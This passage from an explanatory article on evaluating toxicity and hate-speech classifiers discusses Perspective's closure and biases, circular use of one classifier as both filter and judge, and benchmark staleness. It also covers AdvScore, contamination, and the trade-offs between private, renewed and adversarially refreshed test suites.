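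The definition also assumes that toxicity drives people away, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. The same comment may repel some readers and attract others, so its likely effect is hard to label from the text alone.

Researchers have often used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, to measure other things, such as hate speech or political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human judgements of incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. That is a good reason not to use Perspective to measure incivility, but it doesn't show how well Perspective detects what Jigsaw meant by toxicity.

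Errors that several good models share can point to such disagreements. In Wang and Song's 2026 study, most of the HateCheck cases that all four models got wrong depended on whether abuse of unprotected people counts as hate. Testers can remove disputed cases or keep them and score them differently. Bowman and Dahl suggest accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support, or asking the model to predict how annotators' answers will split. Predicting the split requires many more annotations per case. A moderation service still has to decide whether to remove each post, so it needs a rule for the disputed ones.

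### When one tool is both judge and subject

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They sorted 223 of these by use, and the other 18 were critiques. Perspective was one of the systems under test in 83 of the sorted papers. In the other 140, researchers used it as a measuring instrument: to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29.

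Researchers can label a dataset with Perspective's scores, train a model on those labels, and then use Perspective to grade the model. If Perspective misclassifies 10% of the comments in a test, a model that copies all of its decisions, including the errors, would score 100%, while a model that classifies every comment correctly would score 90%.

A score can mislead when the same classifier filters the training data and checks the finished model. Perspective flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often, so a developer who removes flagged text from the training data leaves a model with fewer examples of how some communities write. Checking the model with Perspective is then unlikely to reveal what is missing. Hartmann and colleagues support this argument with published examples of each step, but they have not measured how much using the same classifier for both steps changes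 the final models.

A score can also mislead when the judge changes over time. When other researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore the same outputs from an existing comparison of 37 language models, the ranking changed.

Nobody will be able to run such a check after December 31, 2026, because Perspective will close. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. They can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored a new test case or a reworded one.

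Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to be independent of the systems it evaluates, to give a fixed version number with every result, and to state clearly what it measures. They found no existing classifier that meets even the last two requirements together. They also point out that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their own tools, so the long list of known faults doesn't show that Perspective was worse.

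Several recent test suites for guard models take their labels from votes among language models. If one of those models, or a guard trained on its answers, is then tested on that suite, its agreement with the labels may partly reflect shared mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, and publishing the model's settings and instructions when a language model acts as the judge.

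### How to tell when a suite is out of date

A suite can become less useful even if nobody trains on it, because people coin new words and find new ways around filters. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared 20 models' rankings on HateCheck with their rankings on more recent language. The rank correlation was −0.27 on dated Reddit posts (90% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.13) and −0.07 on sentences with newly coined words (−0.44 to 0.32). These intervals are too wide to show that models that do well on HateCheck do badly on newer language, but they make a strong positive correlation unlikely.

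A suite also loses its value as an adversarial test once models find it no harder than people do. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measure this with a score called AdvScore. For each question, they use people's and models' answers to estimate the probability that a skilled person and a skilled model will get it right. If μ is the person's probability minus the model's, the score is

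μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people, and κ measures how well the question separates stronger from weaker participants. Dividing by 1 + δ gives less credit to a question that may be hard only because it is ambiguous. A negative score means that models do better than people.

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four sets of adversarial questions, using ten models released over several years. Two of the sets had scored below zero since 2022, so they no longer contained questions that were harder for models than for people. The researchers' own set scored highest, at 0.31, but they had used AdvScore to reward its writers. The method also needs answers from many people, and for hate speech those people would first have to agree on a definition.

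### Private tests, renewal and fresh attacks

Testers can respond by keeping cases secret, replacing them regularly or attacking the current classifier again. Each method deals with different problems:

| Method | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Models memorising the cases | Familiar sentence patterns, new language |
| Scheduled renewal | Leaked cases, outdated language | Weaknesses that the writers didn't think of |
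| Fresh attacks | Weaknesses of the current classifier | Fair comparison between classifiers or years |

A model's score can be inflated even when the test set is private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways in which information can inflate a score, and a private test set prevents only the first, in which the cases themselves enter the training data. The model may also have trained on the documents the writers used to make the cases, on later reports that reveal the answers, or on many similar items. Finally, a model with access to the web or to files may find the answers during the test.

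Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a model succeed without the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a hate speech detector ought to have seen current slurs, but it shouldn't pass because it recognises the test writers' favourite sentence structure. To check for contamination, they suggest choosing a set of harmless changes to the test cases in advance and reporting scores on both versions.

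A private set also becomes less private with use. Testing a commercial service means sending the cases to its provider, and a developer who keeps adjusting a classifier until it passes can fit the classifier to the set without ever reading the cases. Scores on small private sets also have sampling uncertainty, which was about 8 percentage points either way for Young's 145 new prompts.

Renewing test cases limits the damage from leaks because old answers don't help with new cases. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this with newly generated multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance. Three leading models had to guess a missing answer option, which is easier if a model has seen the question before. They succeeded much less often on the new questions than on those from existing tests. They still guessed a few correctly,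 perhaps because the generated options followed a pattern. New cases made from last year's templates would have the same weakness, so test writers need new sentence structures and current vocabulary.

An updated suite may be easier or harder than the old one, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable. Suppose last year's classifier scored 90% on last year's suite, and this year's classifier scores 88% on the new one. If last year's classifier gets only 80% on the new suite, then despite its lower score, the new classifier is eight points better on current cases. To make this comparison, testers need to keep the old classifier and run it on the new cases. They often can't do this with a commercial service, because the company may have replaced the old version.

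*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) treats periodic renewal and adversarial collection as separate forms of dynamic testing, and the two fit different schedules. A team can renew its suite once or twice a year, but it needs fresh attacks after each retraining and whenever users find a new way past the filter. Once people have confirmed the labels of the inputs that fooled the classifier, the team can add those inputs to the old cases and rerun them all before each release to check whether a known fault has returned. To compare its classifier with another, the team should use cases that nobody selected by attacking either one.
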